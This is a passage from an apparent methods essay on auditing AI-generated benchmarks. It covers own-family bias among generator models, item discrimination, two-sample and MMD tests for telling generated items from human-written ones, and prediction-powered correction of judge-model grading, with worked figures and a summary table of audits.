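When several models each write part of a test, the builder can look for self-bias without writing a second version, as long as they record which model wrote each item. Using several models also reduces self-bias.

*BenchBench* (March 2026) does this on a large scale. It starts from four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. A program summarises each benchmark's topics and typical terms on a "domain card". Six models then write tests from the cards, with quotas for topic, difficulty and question format, and ten models answer them. Versions in Chinese and versions about images bring the total to nine sets of tests. The models wrote 16,669 items, of which 14,893 passed the filters for faulty or ambiguous questions. Perlitz and colleagues' 2024 tool of the same name, which measures agreement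 between benchmarks, is a separate project.

The English computer science test had two more generators and two more test-takers, so it covers eight model families. For each family, the researchers calculated

own-family gap = accuracy on its own questions − accuracy on other families' questions

*OenoBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about wine, uses the same measure and aims for a value near zero. But the gap also depends on how hard each family's questions are, as *BenchBench* acknowledges. Its published averages allow a rough correction. The third column below shows how much easier a family's questions were than the others' for all test-takers combined, and the last column subtracts this from the gap. All figures are in percentage points, rounded after the calculation.

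| Family | Own-family gap | Ease of its questions | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |

The correction reverses the sign of the gap for Qwen, Gemini and Llama. It is approximate, because the averages used to estimate how easy each family's questions are cover only objectively graded questions and include that family's own answers. After the correction, only Claude's gap is larger than about one standard error. Claude still did worse on its own questions, but with eight families, one gap of that size could be chance.

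Giving every generator the same assignments would make the comparison fairer. For the balanced part of SHELF, Bommarito gave 15 models the same specifications for subject, genre, audience and length, so differences between their documents come from the writing rather than the choice of topic.

Averages over families can hide large effects, just as tau can. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that use online tools, models scored only 0.5 points higher on average on tasks written by their own model family. But GLM-5.1 scored 25.5 points higher and GPT-5.4 mini 28.2, while MiniMax M3 scored 19.0 points lower. GLM-5.1 scored 50.3% overall, ahead of the third-placed model's 46.4%. On tasks from other families it also scored 46.4%, so its lead over third place disappeared. Removing every model's own-family tasks still left the ranking almost unchanged (Spearman correlation 0.997).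 GLM's family may also have written easier tasks, in which case removing them only from GLM-5.1's score would unfairly lower it.

### Using models' answers to find faulty items

If strong models get a question wrong and weak ones get it right, the answer key may be wrong. *BenchBench* measures this with *discrimination*, the correlation between answering one item correctly and scoring well on the rest. Depending on the generator, 7.0% to 12.3% of items had negative discrimination.

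Most of these items are probably not seriously faulty. Two people rated a sample of the generated items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 of 146 (3.4%). The published agreement figures imply that both raters flagged only one of the five. A very easy item can have negative discrimination just because one good model got it wrong, so the measure is better for choosing which items to read than for deleting items automatically.

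Generators with more rejected items also wrote items that separated models less well, with a reported correlation of −0.62 across six generators. Without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures, the published averages give a correlation of only −0.15.

*RankJudge* gives better evidence that models' answers can point to bad items. The ambiguous and faulty pairs that people identified were concentrated among those that were hardest for the model judges. A small model trained on the hardest fifth of the pairs scored less than half as well as one trained on an equal number from the easiest three-fifths. The researchers therefore dropped the hardest 5%. This probably removed some good questions too, and hard questions are the most useful for separating the best judges. The method also can't find a wrong label that matches most of the models' answers.

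### Telling generated items from human-written ones

If generated and human-written items came from the same distribution, with the same mix of topics, lengths and phrasing, no classifier could reliably tell them apart. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to turn this into a statistical test. The auditor labels equal numbers of both kinds of item by source, shuffles them and sets some aside. A classifier trains on the rest, then predicts the source of the items set aside. If the two kinds do not differ, its accuracy should be near 50%.

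With 200 items set aside, the standard error of chance-level accuracy is 3.5 points, so an accuracy above about 56% is significant at the 5% level. With 2,000 items, 52% is enough. The probability of detecting a real difference is approximately

Φ[(ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²)]

where n is the number of items set aside, ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 0.5, and Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to that value. If the true accuracy is 55%, a test on 200 items will detect the difference only 41% of the time, while 2,000 items will almost always be enough.

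Failing to find a difference in a small sample is weak evidence that there is none. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a model judge classified 30 real and 30 generated course reviews as real or generated. Its accuracy in the final round was 43%, with a 95% interval from 32% to 56%. The study's preset criterion for equivalence was accuracy within ten points of chance, and this interval was too wide to establish that. The judge labelled all 30 generated reviews and 26 of the real ones as real, so it may have been biased toward that label. A trained classifier might have found differences that it missed.

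Another approach is to turn each item into an embedding and measure the distance between the two groups. One such measure is *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity of two human items + average similarity of two generated items − 2 × average similarity of a human and a generated item

If the three averages were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.52, MMD² would be 0.06. The auditor then shuffles the "human" and "generated" labels many times, recalculating MMD² each time, to see whether chance could produce a value that large.

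Some other distances compare only the groups' means and covariances (how much the numbers vary, alone and together). *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) points out that they miss any difference that leaves those unchanged. For example, a group with half its values at −1 and half at +1 has the same mean and variance as a standard bell curve.

*ACTG-ARL* (2025) warns that weak embedding models can make generated text look closer to real text than it is, and that several common ones process at most 256 tokens. If a reading test puts a long passage before each question, such a model might not process the question at all. For MAUVE, a similarity score with a maximum of 1, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends first comparing two separate sets of real texts, because even those may score below 1. The comparison with generated text should then use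 samples of the same size.

### When a detectable difference affects the ranking

A classifier could separate two tests perfectly if one used British spelling and the other American, though the spelling would hardly affect the scores. A difference between tests changes the ranking only if it helps some systems more than others.

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with real questions. Its test for web-browsing agents has 300 questions written by Korean speakers and 100 written by Claude Opus 4.7. A classifier separated the two sets with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The MMD test gave p = 0.005, the lowest value possible with 200 shuffles. Much of the difference was in length and topic. The generated questions averaged 248 characters, compared with 174 for the human-written ones, and a third of them were about science, IT or academia,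 compared with 7%. A classifier given only length, topic category and question type still scored 0.828.

Despite these differences, the nine models scored on both sets ranked in almost the same order on both. Only 3 of the 36 pairs changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.83. In each of those pairs, the two models were within three points of each other on the human-written questions.

GPT-5.5's lead over people changed much more, shrinking from 14 questions on the human-written set to 3 on the generated set. With 30 minutes per question, Korean speakers solved 1 of 30 human-written questions and 8 of 30 generated ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 15 and 11. The builders had kept only the generated questions that two other AI models got wrong, which probably made the generated set harder for models than for people.

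Length could matter more in other comparisons, such as the one between search methods for the Warsaw university chatbot.

Once an auditor knows how generated text differs from real text, they can remove that feature and rank the systems again. SHELF's documents name their own subject class in the first 200 words 19.1% of the time, compared with 6.1% for passages from real books. But deleting the words that match a document's labels barely changed the ranking.

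A test that uses only the text of the questions also cannot detect wrong labels. If two sets had the same questions but one had a faulty answer key, no classifier could separate them by that text.

### Correcting scores with a small human-labelled sample

If a model judge grades answers too generously, people can grade a random sample and use the difference to correct the overall score. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*:

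corrected score = average machine grade + average of (human grade − machine grade)

The corrected score is the machine judge's average on the answers that only it graded, plus the average difference between human and machine grades on a random sample that both graded. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 5,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200, the judge accepts 164 and people accept 152. The average difference is (152 − 164)/200 = −0.06, so the corrected score is 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74.

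People accepted 76% of the sample, so the human grades alone would have given 0.76. But the judge accepted 82% of the sample and only 80% of the other answers, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly better answers. The correction takes this into account. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected score is right on average, however biased the judge is, provided that the human grades are correct and the sample is representative. For right-or-wrong grades, its variance formula amounts to

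variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

where p is the share the judge accepts, n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, m is the size of the human-graded sample, d is how often the judge and people disagree, and b is the average difference between them. If the judge wrongly accepted 16 answers in the sample and wrongly rejected 4, d is 0.10. The 95% margin of error is then about 4.4 points, compared with 5.9 for the 200 human grades alone. With 30% disagreement and the same average difference, it would be 7.6 points, and using the judge would make the estimate worse. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the weight of the machine grades when they are less useful.

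*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) was an early paper applying these methods to comparing AI models. A benchmark builder who wants a ranking should have people grade a sample of each system's answers. If a judge model overrates its own answers by six points and another model's by one, subtracting the same average error from both scores would leave its five-point advantage in place.

Small samples still leave the ranking quite uncertain. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used human-verified labels for 5% of the items to correct the ranking on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The corrected ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the true one, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.89.

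*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) says that most versions of the method assume the choice of sample does not depend on earlier results, and it develops a version for cases where it does. A builder who has people grade only the closest contests therefore can't use the simple formula above.

The same correction works for a faulty answer key if people supply the right answers for a sample of questions. It corrects for errors in the labels but not for an unrepresentative choice of questions, such as the overly specific ones that van Elburg and colleagues got from GPT-4o. If a chatbot answers 90% of specific questions and 60% of vague ones correctly, and users ask equal numbers of each, its accuracy in use is 75%. Its score on a generated test with only specific questions will be 90%, even if people grade every answer perfectly. Fixing that requires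 questions from real users, or at least generated questions with a mix similar to theirs.

### What each audit can find

| Audit | What it detects | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual check | Wrong, unclear or invalid items | Repetition and low difficulty across the set | A random sample and careful readers |
| Partial-input test | Clues that give away the answer | Wrong labels and unrepresentative questions | A classifier trained on similar items |
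| Generator swap | An advantage for the model that wrote the test | Biases that both generators share | A second generator and a new run of every system |
| Own-family gap | An advantage for related models | Biases that all the generators share | Several generators with the same assignments |
| Discrimination | Items that may have a wrong answer key | Mistakes that most models share | Answers from many different models |
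| Rank agreement with a human-written test | Changes in the order of systems | One system's large move, if only the overall figure is reported | A human-written test of the same skill |
| Distribution test | Differences in topic, length and wording | Wrong labels, and whether a difference affects scores | Enough comparable human-written items |
| Prediction-powered correction | The average grading or labelling error for each system | Unrepresentative questions | Human labels for a random sample |
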